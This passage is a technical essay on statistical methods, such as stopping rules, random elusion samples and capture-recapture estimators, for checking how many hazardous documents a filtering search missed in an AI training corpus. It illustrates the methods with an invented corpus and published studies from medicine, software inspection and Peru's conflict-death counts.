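relevant ones when sampling began (the brackets mean rounding down). The reviewers use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the chance that a sample of *n* would contain *k* or fewer of these *K* documents. They stop when it falls below 5%.

For the invented corpus, with 36,000 hazardous documents found and a target of 90%, *K* starts at 4,001. The developer could stop after nearly 296,500 labels if none of them turned up a hazardous document, much as in an ordinary elusion test. Finding one hazardous document would raise the number of labels needed to about 469,000.

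Reviewers repeat this test as they go, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally correct for the repetition. In their simulations of six scenarios, the rule stopped too early in close to the intended 5% of cases, so they consider the problem minor in practice.

They also propose a version that skips the random sample and treats the most recently read stretch of the ranking as if it were one. They reason that documents near the top should be at least as likely to be relevant as those further down, so a stretch with few or no relevant documents is good evidence that few remain in the rest. On 21 collections with a 95% target, this version missed the target in 1% of runs and reduced the reading by 17% on average, compared with 3% and 15% for the version that uses a random sample.

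For a removal search, the assumption behind the version that requires less reading is dangerous. Suppose the developer reads the 4 million documents just below the threshold and removes the 4,000 misses there, bringing the total found to 40,000. The developer then reads the next 264,000 in order of score and finds no hazardous documents, because those in the blind spots have even lower scores. The test would pass for a target of 90%, although true recall is 80%. A random sample of the same size would have contained about seven hazardous documents on average, with roughly a 1 in 800 chance of containing none.

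### Trusting the model's own probabilities

Some stopping rules need no random sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) proposes one called Quant, which estimates recall from the classifier's probability that each document is relevant. It divides the sum of these probabilities for the documents already read by the sum for the whole collection. A second version, QuantCI, is met only when the lower end of a confidence interval for recall reaches the target.

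Quant depends on the classifier being calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the documents it gives a probability of 1% are relevant. When hazards are rare, small calibration errors across many documents can add up to a large error in the estimated recall. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are correct except in the low-score stratum, where it gives each of the 392 million documents a one-in-a-million chance of being hazardous. Those documents would add only 392 to the expected misses, and the estimated recall would be 89%. If it gave each a one-in-10,000 chance instead, they would add 39,200, and the estimated recall would be 45%. No ordinary test set could show which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

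QuantCI wouldn't help much. Its interval allows only for chance and assumes the probabilities are right. If each document in the remaining pool is assigned a probability of one in a million, the interval extends only about 130 misses either way. Yang and colleagues describe the same weakness on a smaller scale. When the last few relevant documents are hard to find, the model underestimates how many remain, so the rule overestimates recall and stops the search too soon.

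### How the rules compare in recent tests

*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 15 stopping rules on 81 collections that people had already screened in full. The table gives the results for five of the rules at a target recall of 95%. Extra reading is the average share of documents past the ideal stopping point that reviewers would still have read.

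| Rule | Simulations that missed the target | Average recall | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| QBCB | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| QuantCI | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Countdown from a random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
| Quant | 91% | 24% | Stopped too early |

At a target of 80%, QuantCI missed the target in 3% of simulations and QBCB in 1%, while the hypergeometric test still never missed it. Müller-Hansen, one of the test's inventors, co-wrote the comparison. The estimate of QBCB's extra reading also excludes the work of finding relevant documents for its sample.

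Quant did far worse here than in Yang's experiments on news articles, where it and QuantCI had the smallest average errors of the rules tested. The scores may explain part of the difference. Yang's team used logistic regression, which is designed to produce probabilities. Repke's team switched between several kinds of model, and they warn that some scores measure something other than probability, such as distance from a decision boundary.

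These results are a poor guide to how the rules would perform on a training corpus. The largest collection had 13,095 documents, and the team excluded collections with less than 1% relevant material. Prevalence in the invented corpus is 80 times lower than that cut-off. The comparison also left out rules that need closer integration with the ranking software, including one based on Chao's capture-recapture estimator.

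Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a single model to decide when to stop for several recall targets, and reported good results against other methods on six benchmark datasets. But a policy learned from past collections gives no guarantee for a new one with different blind spots. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) drops the recall target and proposes stopping when there is enough evidence for the decision the review will inform. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the expected value of that decision against the effort of reading more. These two approaches suit medicine, where ten more trials may not change the conclusion about a drug. A search to remove hazardous data has no such conclusion to settle, and the model will train on whatever the developer leaves in.

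### Why the labels that improved a search can't certify it

Suppose an auditor labels 296,500 documents from the remaining pool and finds ten hazardous ones. The developer studies them and writes ten new rules, each catching one of the ten and a few dozen similar pages. Together the rules remove 500 of the 14,000 misses. The auditor's sample now contains no misses, and anyone who reused it would certify that fewer than 4,000 remained. But 13,500 remain, and a new sample of the same size would contain about ten of them.

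The original sample represented the pool when the auditor drew it, but no longer did after the developer removed the misses it revealed and left nearly all the others. Retraining a classifier on the ten documents causes the same problem but is harder to notice, since the classifier will do better on those ten than on hazardous documents it has never seen. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that even learning whether an audit passed or failed gives the developer some information about the sample, so a search redesigned in response needs new labels.

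The restriction applies to changing the search. An auditor may still use early labels to choose which documents to label next, as Marchant and Rubinstein do, if the search stays fixed and the auditor follows a valid rule set in advance.

A developer who expects to need several attempts can use error spending, in which the auditor divides the permitted 5% chance of a false certificate among the planned rounds and draws a new sample for each. With five rounds at 1% each, a clean sample would need about 456,000 labels instead of 296,500 to certify fewer than 4,000 misses, but the chance of a false certificate in any of the five rounds would stay within 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also mention confidence sequences, which give bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. These let an auditor stop at any point without sequential bias, though the bounds are wider than those for a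 sample size fixed in advance.

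## Estimating misses from the overlap of two searches

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of hazardous documents from the overlap between two searches. The auditor labels only documents that a detector has flagged, whereas random sampling requires labels from the remaining pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that labels from the removed set alone can't bound the number of misses, so the estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions.

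Biologists developed the method to count animals. Suppose a biologist nets 200 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later, the biologist nets 150 fish and finds marks on 30. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 200 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, and the lake holds about 1,000 fish. Epidemiologists now do the same with overlapping lists of patients or drug users, counting each appearance on a list as a capture.

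### The formula and its margin of error

Let *a* be the number of hazardous documents that detector A catches, *b* the number that B catches, and *m* the number that both catch. If B's catches are a fair sample of all *N* hazardous documents, the share of them that A also caught, *m*/*b*, estimates A's recall, *a*/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

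Subtracting the documents that at least one detector caught leaves the estimated misses:

misses = (caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / (caught by both).

The estimate is biased when the counts are small, and it doesn't exist when the overlap is zero. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend Chapman's correction for small samples:

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

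with a standard error equal to the square root of

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)].

If search A finds six documents and search B finds five, with one in common, the basic formula gives an estimated total of 30 and Chapman's gives 20. With counts in the thousands, the two estimates are almost identical.

In the invented corpus, search A catches 30,000 hazardous documents, search B catches 24,000, and both catch 18,000 of the same documents. The estimated total is 30,000 × 24,000 / 18,000, or 40,000. The two searches together removed 36,000, so the estimated recall is 90%. Chapman's standard error is about 94, which gives a 95% interval of about 39,800 to 40,200 for the total.

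The corpus actually contains 50,000 hazardous documents, and recall is 72%. The estimate is wrong by more than 100 standard errors because it counts only the 40,000 documents that at least one detector could have caught. A catches 75% of these and B catches 60%, and their catches are independent within this group, so the formula gives exactly 40,000. Neither detector can catch the other 10,000, so the counts of A's catches, B's catches and their overlap would be the same however many such documents there were.

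More data doesn't correct the underestimate. In a corpus ten times as large with the same proportions, the relative margin would shrink from 0.46% to 0.15%, but the estimate would be 400,000, give or take about 580, and the true total would be 500,000.

The narrow interval requires labelling all 4 million documents the detectors flagged, because the three counts include only confirmed hazardous documents. This would cost about $10,000 at the model prices assumed earlier, plus expert review. An auditor who instead labelled a random 10,000 of them might find 30 hazardous documents caught only by A, 15 only by B and 45 by both. The estimate would still be 4,000 misses, but with a wider range of about 2,000 to 8,000.

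### Keeping the counts comparable

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study that compared two databases, lists six conditions for using the method. Several concern record-keeping, and a careful auditor of a text corpus can meet these.

Both searches must cover the same closed population, meaning that no documents are added or removed between them. If a developer deletes a random tenth of the documents after running A, and adds a new crawl containing as many hazardous documents as were deleted, B can no longer find a tenth of A's catches. The overlap then falls to 16,200, and the estimate rises from 40,000 to about 44,400. If the developer removes all of A's catches before running B, the overlap is zero and the basic formula fails because it divides by the overlap. Running both detectors on one frozen copy of the corpus avoids these problems.

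The auditor also has to recognise when both detectors have found the same document. This is easy if both record the same document identifier, but harder if one ran before deduplication and the other after it, or if two teams recorded web addresses in different forms. Missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high, while false matches have the opposite effect. If the auditor misses 5% of the true matches, the overlap is 17,100 and the estimate is about 42,100.

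Copies also make the formula understate the margin of error, even when the matching is perfect, because a detector will usually catch all the copies of an article or none of them. If every hazardous text in the corpus had ten copies, the true margin would be about three times as wide as the one the formula gives.

False positives can raise or lower the estimate. A labeller with 99.9% specificity would wrongly confirm about 4,000 of the harmless documents in the removed set. If only A had flagged half of these and only B the other half, the estimated number of misses would rise from 4,000 to about 6,200. If both detectors had flagged all of them, the larger overlap would lower the estimate to about 3,300. Two keyword-driven detectors will probably flag the same harmless virology papers, which makes the search look better than it is.

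### Detectors with the same blind spots

The remaining conditions are much harder to meet. The two searches must be independent, and every hazardous document must be equally easy to catch. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) separates dependence caused by communication between two lists from dependence caused by the nature of the cases, which can arise even if the lists operate separately. A developer can stop two teams from sharing results, but some documents will still be hard for both detectors to catch.

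A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be A's average chance of catching a hazardous document, *q* be B's, and *c* the covariance between the two chances, which is positive if the documents that are easy for A tend to be easy for B. The expected overlap is *N* × (*pq* + *c*), so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate comes out at about

*N* × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*).

In the invented corpus, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.48, so independent detectors would both catch 28.8% of the hazardous documents. These detectors both catch 36%, so the estimate is 28.8/36, or 80%, of the true number. The formula also shows that unequal catchability does not bias the estimate by itself. If one detector had the same chance of catching every hazardous document, *c* would be zero, no matter how much the other detector's chances varied between documents.

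Positive dependence is common in other fields. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that it often makes the Lincoln-Petersen estimate too low in public health and demography. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cancer registries that use death certificates and hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases.

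We should expect the same from text detectors. If a developer extracts keywords from a set of virology papers and trains a classifier on the same papers, both detectors will do well on text that resembles a virology paper and badly on a forum post in plain words. Two classifiers built on the same base model will probably both do badly in a language the model learned poorly. Detectors can also share a labeller's mistakes. In the *Deep Ignorance* search, Llama 3.3 70B both extracted the keywords and labelled some of the classifier's training pages, so both detectors could miss any kind of hazardous text that Llama failed to recognise.

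A large overlap between two searches can mean that there was little left to find, or that both searches found the same easy documents. Chen and colleagues saw no consistent improvement from adding a named-entity list to their classifier, and either explanation could account for this.

Dependence can also be negative, for example if a developer builds B to catch what A misses. The overlap is then smaller than it would be by chance, and the method overestimates the misses. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes lists that tend to cover different regions. For text, the regions could be languages. Suppose 40,000 hazardous documents are split equally between English and Portuguese, and one detector catches 80% of the English and 20% of the Portuguese, while the other does the reverse. Each catches 20,000 documents, the overlap is 6,400, and the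 estimated total is 62,500. Estimating each language separately and adding the results gives the correct 40,000.

Separate estimates can't account for documents that neither detector can catch. If both fail on Portuguese, all three counts for that language are zero and the method gives no estimate. If neither detector catches anything among 8 million Portuguese documents, an auditor should at least suspect that both are missing hazardous ones.

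### When one detector feeds the other

In a two-stage search, where the classifier is run only on documents that the keyword list has flagged, the overlap contains no information about misses. If B ran after A in the invented corpus, it would catch 18,000 hazardous documents, all of which A had already caught. The estimate would be 30,000 × 18,000 / 18,000 = 30,000, the number that A caught. If A had caught only 300, the estimate would be 300. Chapman's standard error would be zero, because no document was caught only by B. An auditor would conclude with apparent certainty that the keyword list had found everything, when its recall was 60%.

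Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture*, describe the same mistake in counts of drug users. Courts and police refer people to treatment, so the same people appear on two lists. They call these people "precaptured" and compare them to fish that someone sets aside from the first net and counts towards the second catch. Such cases provide no information about the size of the population.

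Partial referral also biases the result. Suppose A and B run separately, but B's team receives 6,000 of the documents that only A caught and adds them to its list. B's count rises to 30,000 and the overlap to 24,000. The estimated total falls to 37,500, and the estimated recall rises to 96%, although nobody has found more hazardous documents.

To use the method on a two-stage search, the auditor has to run the classifier on documents that the keyword list didn't flag. A random sample is enough if running it on all of them is impractical. In a random 1% of the invented corpus, B would catch about 240 hazardous documents, and A would have caught about 180 of those, which puts A's recall at 75%. This removes the error caused by running the searches in sequence, but not the error caused by both searches tending to miss the same documents.

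### How the estimate changes with dependence

The odds ratio measures the dependence between two detectors. Among the hazardous documents that B catches in the invented corpus, A catches 18,000 and misses 6,000, odds of 3 to 1. Among those that B misses, A catches 12,000 and misses 14,000, odds of about 0.86 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. It would be 1 if the detectors were independent.

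El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the Lincoln-Petersen estimate by setting this ratio to 1. For any other value, the estimated misses are multiplied by the ratio:

misses = odds ratio × (caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / (caught by both).

The three counts in the next table are always those of the invented corpus. Only the assumed odds ratio changes.

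| Assumed odds ratio | Estimated misses | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 38,000 | 95% |
| 1 (independent) | 4,000 | 40,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 44,000 | 82% |
| 3.5 (true value) | 14,000 | 50,000 | 72% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 56,000 | 64% |
| 10 | 40,000 | 76,000 | 47% |

All six rows fit the data perfectly. Two searches give three counts, and the Lincoln-Petersen model uses all three to estimate the total and the two detectors' recalls, leaving none to test whether the searches are dependent. With three or more searches, an auditor can model some kinds of dependence.

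Sun and colleagues suggest stating limits on the odds ratio and reporting the range of totals they allow, instead of a single estimate. An auditor who could defend a ratio between 1 and 5 would report 4,000 to 20,000 misses, and a recall between 64% and 90%, before allowing for chance. In a human rights application, *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) varied the assumed ratio and found that the estimates under stronger positive dependence stayed within an order of magnitude of the estimate under independence. An auditor needs much more precision than that, because recall falls from 90% to 47% when the total rises from 40,000 to 76,000, which is less than double.

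An auditor can measure the odds ratio on known documents, where it is possible to count those that both detectors miss, but the result is misleading if the known documents all come from the 40,000 that the detectors can catch. Out of 1,000 such documents, both detectors would catch about 450, A alone 300, B alone 150, and neither 100. These counts give an odds ratio of 1, which would wrongly suggest that the detectors are independent.

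The method is more useful for showing that a search has failed than that it has succeeded. If the auditor has good reason to think that the counts are accurate and that each search is more likely to find documents the other found, the estimated misses are probably too low and the estimated recall too high. An estimated recall of 50% is then strong evidence that the developer needs to search further, but if the estimate is 90%, the true recall could be 90% or far lower.

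### Tests on medical literature and software

The closest published parallels to a removal search come from medicine, where researchers try to find every trial on a subject. Spoor and colleagues searched the Medline database for randomised trials published in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* between January 1984 and October 1994. Separately, they searched the journal by hand. Airey, Spoor and colleagues, in *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, give the counts:

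| | Found by hand | Not found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Found in Medline | 115 | 35 |
| Not found in Medline | 8 | 2.4 (estimated) |

The estimated total was 160 trials, with a 95% interval of 158 to 164, so the two searches together had apparently found almost 99% of them. The Medline search missed articles with poor indexing or abstracts that didn't describe the study design, while the team attributed the hand search's misses to human error. Because the reasons differed, independence is more plausible here than it is for two classifiers. Some dependence could remain, though, if trials with vague abstracts were also easier for a tired reader to overlook.

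Nobody knew the true number of trials, so the study demonstrated the method without testing its accuracy. The same is true of *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, which estimated that a surgical review with 40 articles had missed three, with an interval of zero to six.

Researchers can test these estimates on software inspections where the number of defects is known. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre in 1994 and 1995. One document, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 known defects. The team treated each inspector as a separate search and tried every combination of inspectors.

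The typical estimate was too low, most of all with few inspectors. No model was satisfactory with fewer than four. With two, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate did worse than a simpler model that treats both inspectors as equally able. It also could not be calculated for 27 of the 139 pairs, as happens when two inspectors find no defects in common. With three inspectors, even the best-performing model was typically off by more than 27%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, likewise attributes underestimates of the remaining faults to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet.

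These tests involved a few dozen defects, so chance affected the estimates much more than it would in a corpus with thousands of hazardous documents. But chance alone doesn't explain why the typical estimate was too low. Some defects are harder for everyone to find, just as some hazardous documents are harder for every detector to catch.

El Emam and Laitenberger argue for using the method anyway. They simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty, and judged six estimators by whether each led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's did best, and following it worked better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. A developer could take a high estimate of misses as a reason to search again. Relying on a low estimate to stop searching is riskier, because the method usually underestimates misses.

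### Choosing a second search that fails differently

A second search gives a better estimate if its misses are mostly unrelated to the first's. Two classifiers that take the same text as input are a poor choice, even if one is much larger. A search that uses metadata, such as which sites link to a page or who published it, might find hazardous documents regardless of their wording or language. A separate team could build a detector from different source material and a different base model, and have speakers of other languages choose the terms. Both teams still need the same definition of hazardous, or they will be counting different populations.

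The second search can have low recall if it finds every kind of hazardous document at the same rate. Suppose a metadata search finds 20% of each kind in the invented corpus, including those in the blind spots. The auditor can treat A and B together as the first search, which caught 36,000 documents. The metadata search finds 10,000, of which the first search had already caught 7,200. The estimate is 36,000 × 10,000 / 7,200, or 50,000, which is correct. B caught more than twice as many hazardous documents as the metadata search, but comparing B with A gave an estimate that was 10,000 too low.

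A real metadata search would probably not find all documents equally well, since obscure formats and languages may also have fewer links and less complete records. If the search found 22% of the documents that A or B could catch and 12% of those in the blind spots, it would still find 10,000, but 7,920 of them would already be in the removed set. The estimated total would be about 45,500 and the estimated recall 79%. That is closer to the truth than 90%, but the auditor wouldn't know that it was still 7 points too high.

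### A random sample as the second search

A random sample is equally likely to include any hazardous document, so the covariance is zero by design and shared blind spots no longer matter. Epidemiologists call a sample used this way an anchor stream. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) requires researchers to draw it after the other search has closed, so that neither can influence the other. Nearly everyone selected must also be available for testing, and the test must identify cases without error. An auditor sampling a corpus must meet the same conditions as in an elusion test, and every sampled document must be readable.

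Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, used the design to count breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64. A random sample of 200 patients contained 31 recurrences, of which the reports had identified only 12. The team compared three estimates:

| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
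|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113 to 206 |
| Chapman's formula | 159.0 | 120 to 263 |
| Combined estimate | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

The combined estimate is more precise because it treats the reported cases as known and uses the sample only to estimate the rest. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a simple version, in which ψ is the share of the population in the random sample:

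total = cases found by the first search + (cases found only by the sample) / ψ.

In the invented corpus, a random sample of 1 million documents would contain about 125 hazardous ones, of which the search had removed 90. Lincoln-Petersen gives 36,000 × 125 / 90, or 50,000, with a margin of about 5,400 either way. The combined formula gives 36,000 + 35 × 400, also 50,000, with a margin of about 4,600. Both formulas are correct on average, but their margins are at least 25 times as wide as the margin from comparing A with B, and the auditor has to label a million documents. A sample of 10,000 would contain one or two hazardous documents. About 41% of such samples would include none that the search had removed, so Lincoln-Petersen would give no estimate.

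If the search already removed a hazardous document that appears in the sample, that document adds nothing to the combined formula, because the first term counts it. The auditor can therefore sample only the remaining pool, which makes the second search an ordinary elusion sample.

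## Estimating misses from three or more searches

A third search raises the number of counts from three to seven. The auditor can then estimate the dependence between each pair of searches instead of assuming there is none. But the auditor must still make one assumption about how all three interact, and can't test it with the counts.

### The three-search formula

Suppose the developer of the invented corpus adds detector C. It catches half of the 40,000 documents that A or B could have caught, independently of both, and none of the 10,000 in the blind spots. The table shows how many hazardous documents fall into each group.

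| | C catches | C misses |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both catch | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| A catches, B misses | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| B catches, A misses | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A and B both miss | 2,000 | 12,000 (unknown to the auditor) |

The three detectors together remove 38,000 hazardous documents, so recall has risen from 72% to 76%.

Write n110 for the number of documents that A and B catch and C misses, n001 for the number that only C catches, and so on. The misses are n000. A log-linear model expresses the logarithm of each count as a sum of terms:

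log n*ijk* = *u* + *ai* + *bj* + *ck* + *d*(*ij*) + *e*(*ik*) + *f*(*jk*) + *g*(*ijk*),

where *i*, *j* and *k* are 1 if A, B and C respectively catch the document and 0 if they miss it. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how easily each detector catches documents. The terms *d*, *e* and *f* allow each pair to be dependent, and *g* allows the dependence between two detectors to change according to whether the third catches the document.

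The model has eight unknowns and the auditor has seven counts. The usual solution is to set *g* to zero, which gives

n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011).

For the invented corpus, this is (9,000 × 6,000 × 3,000 × 2,000) / (9,000 × 6,000 × 3,000), or 2,000 misses, with a 95% interval of about 1,800 to 2,200. The estimated recall is 95%. The estimate includes the 2,000 documents that a detector could have caught but didn't, but leaves out all 10,000 in the blind spots.

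The error comes from setting *g* to zero, which assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the documents C catches as among those it misses. The ratio is 1 among the documents C catches. It is actually 6 among those C misses, because they include all the blind spots. The auditor can't calculate the ratio for the missed documents without knowing n000.

The formula does work if C has no blind spots. If C caught half of every kind of document, including those that A and B can't catch, n001 would be 7,000 instead of 2,000 and the other six counts would stay the same. The formula would then correctly give 7,000 misses, even though A and B are strongly dependent. Adding a third search can therefore correct for dependence between the first two, provided that the third isn't weak in the same places.

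Checking how well a model fits the counts doesn't reveal the error. An auditor could try a simpler model in which all three detectors are independent. It has only four unknowns, which leaves three counts to test it, and it fits the invented corpus perfectly. Applying Lincoln-Petersen to any two of the detectors gives a total of 40,000. The three estimates agree because they all leave out the same 10,000 documents. Stephen Fienberg, whose 1972 work introduced log-linear models to this field, assumed that the model describing the observed data also described the unobserved cases. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* quotes him as saying, "We have no way of checking this assumption."

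### Chao's lower bound

In 1987, the statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimator that uses only two numbers: *f*₁, the number of documents that exactly one search found, and *f*₂, the number that exactly two found. If many documents turned up in only one search and few turned up in two, the searches have probably missed many more.

The estimator allows some documents to be harder to catch than others. Suppose each document has its own probability *p* of being caught, which is the same for all three detectors, and that they catch it independently of one another. Adding up over all hazardous documents, the expected counts are

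- missed by all three: *f*₀ = sum of (1 − *p*)³
- found once: *f*₁ = sum of 3*p*(1 − *p*)²
- found twice: *f*₂ = sum of 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, implies that (*f*₁/3)² is at most *f*₀ × *f*₂/3. Rearranging gives

*f*₀ ≥ *f*₁² / (3*f*₂).

The formula with 2*f*₂ in the denominator is for a large number of searches, so with three searches the auditor has to multiply its result by two thirds. In the invented corpus, *f*₁ is 11,000 and *f*₂ is 18,000. The uncorrected formula gives about 3,360 misses and the corrected one about 2,240.

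This lower bound remains valid when some documents are impossible to catch, because those documents have a *p* of zero, so they add to *f*₀ and leave the other counts unchanged. For the invented search, the calculation gives at least 2,240 misses, and the true number is 12,000. The auditor can therefore say that recall is no higher than about 94%. A developer who claimed 99% would have to explain how there could be fewer than 400 misses. The calculation doesn't support a claim of 94% either, because a recall of 76% or 20% is equally consistent with the bound.

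The refutation also works only if its assumptions are roughly right. The detectors in the invented corpus are not equally good, and the bound of 2,240 is slightly more than the 2,000 catchable documents they missed. The error can be far larger when detectors specialise. Suppose 30,000 hazardous documents are split equally among three languages, and each detector catches 90% of the documents in its own language and 10% of those in the other two. Together the detectors miss 2,430 documents. But exactly one detector catches 22,410 documents and exactly two catch only 4,890, so the supposed lower bound on misses is about 34,200. The log-linear formula also fails, giving an estimate of about 26,000. An auditor who suspects such specialisation should calculate the bound separately for each language.

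### Chao's estimator as a stopping rule

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) used the estimator to decide when people screening documents could stop. Reviewing the same collection several times would defeat the purpose of stopping early, so the team replaced the separate reviewers with a committee of five programs. Four were different kinds of classifier, and the fifth chose documents at random. Each program kept its own list of labelled documents and proposed new documents to a single human reviewer. If a program proposed a document that the reviewer had already labelled for another program, it was given the existing label, and the document counted as found twice.

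In one example, the collection had 2,481 papers on viruses in farm animals, 120 of them relevant. After 500 decisions, the committee had found 92 relevant papers, 40 of them once and 33 twice. The estimated number of relevant papers was 92 + 40²/(2 × 33), or about 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145. True recall was 77% and estimated recall was 79%.

The team then ran simulations on 94 collections that people had already screened for systematic reviews, mostly in medicine, with 30 sets of starting documents for each. They tried two versions of the rule. One stopped when recall, calculated from the estimated total, reached the target, and the other used the upper end of the interval as the total. The table compares both versions with two other rules at a target of 95%. AutoStop samples documents with known probabilities and weights them with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

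| Rule | Average recall | Runs that met the target | Share of documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, estimated total | 84% | 10% | 23% |
| Chao, upper end of interval | 95.9% | 70% | 40% |
| AutoStop, upper end of interval | 98.2% | 89% | 74% |
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test, without a random sample | 99.9% | 100% | 82% |

Stopping at the estimated total nearly always meant stopping too soon, as expected, since the estimate is really a lower bound. Stopping at the upper end of the interval worked much better, and when it fell short, it was usually by a small amount. It also required about half as much reading as the two more reliable rules. That may be acceptable for a medical review, but a developer who wants to certify recall needs more than a 70% chance of being right. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in *f*₁ and *f*₂.

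The tests were also easier than a training corpus would be. Bron and colleagues excluded collections with fewer than ten relevant documents, and the method needs five relevant documents to start. The lowest prevalence in any collection was about 0.16%, or 13 times that of the invented corpus. The fifth program helped because it selected documents at random and could reach areas that the classifiers ignored, but at a prevalence of one in 8,000 it would find almost nothing. The four classifiers all represented the text in the same way, by word frequencies with common English words removed, so they could easily miss the same documents.

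### Different totals from the same overlaps

Two populations of different sizes can produce exactly the same overlaps even when every document can be caught, unlike in the invented corpus, where some could not. William Link pointed this out in 2003 for models in which some animals are harder to catch than others. The example below uses a construction from *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, with numbers chosen to suit a text search. Three equally good detectors run independently on each of two corpora.

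| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 30,000 with a 40% chance of being caught by each detector, 5,000 with an 80% chance | 20,000 with a 20% chance, 20,000 with a 60% chance |
| Found once | 13,440 | 13,440 |
| Found twice | 10,560 | 10,560 |
| Found three times | 4,480 | 4,480 |
| Missed | 6,520 | 11,520 |
| Recall | 81% | 71% |

The expected counts would be the same in both cases, however carefully an auditor labelled the documents. The log-linear formula estimates about 9,240 misses, which is wrong for both corpora, while Chao's lower bound of about 5,700 holds for both.

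The two corpora illustrate a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data wouldn't determine the quantity of interest. The paper proves that a model that divides a population into classes, each with its own catch probabilities, is identifiable only if there are at least twice as many searches as classes. Two classes therefore require four searches, so an auditor with only three can't allow for even a single split between easy and hard documents. Modeling real hazardous text probably takes more than two classes.

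Adding searches doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because *K* searches give 2^*K* − 1 observable patterns and there is always one more unknown than there are counts. The standard assumption also gets harder to judge. With two searches, it is that they are independent; with three, that two odds ratios are equal; and with four, that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal. An auditor might have an opinion about whether two classifiers share a weakness, but few people could say whether the four-search assumption is plausible for a corpus.

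Simulations can't show which assumption to choose either. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) reports that its estimators perform well when the simulated data are generated and analysed under the same assumption, but a developer doesn't know which assumption holds for a real corpus.

### The dispute over Peru's conflict deaths

Researchers who count the victims of wars call this approach multiple-systems estimation. Their lists come from human rights groups, government offices and truth commissions, and each source may reach some kinds of victim far more easily than others. In Peru, one important group appeared almost entirely on one list, and researchers have long argued about the resulting estimates.

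Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the conflict of 1980 to 2000 between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Six sources together documented 21,951 deaths. In 2003 the commission's analysts, led by Patrick Ball, estimated the total at 69,280, with a 95% interval of 61,007 to 77,551. They attributed 31,331 deaths to the Shining Path and 20,458 to the state. Ball writes in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* that the country was shocked by the finding that the guerrillas had killed more people than the army and police.

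Killings by the Shining Path were the hardest to estimate. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, explain that the commission's own list held 9,034 killings by the group, while the other five lists held only 707 records between them. The lists overlapped too little for a direct estimate in most places. The analysts divided the country into 59 regions and merged the four smallest lists into one, leaving three. In each region they estimated the deaths caused by both sides together, then those caused by the state alone, and subtracted the second estimate from the first.

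In 2019 Silvio Rendon argued that this subtraction had inflated the total for the Shining Path. He estimated killings directly in the nine regions that had enough overlap and extrapolated to the other 50. His main estimate was 18,341 killings by the Shining Path, with a 95% interval of 15,637 to 21,045. If both this estimate and the commission's estimate for the state were right, the state killed more people than the Shining Path did.

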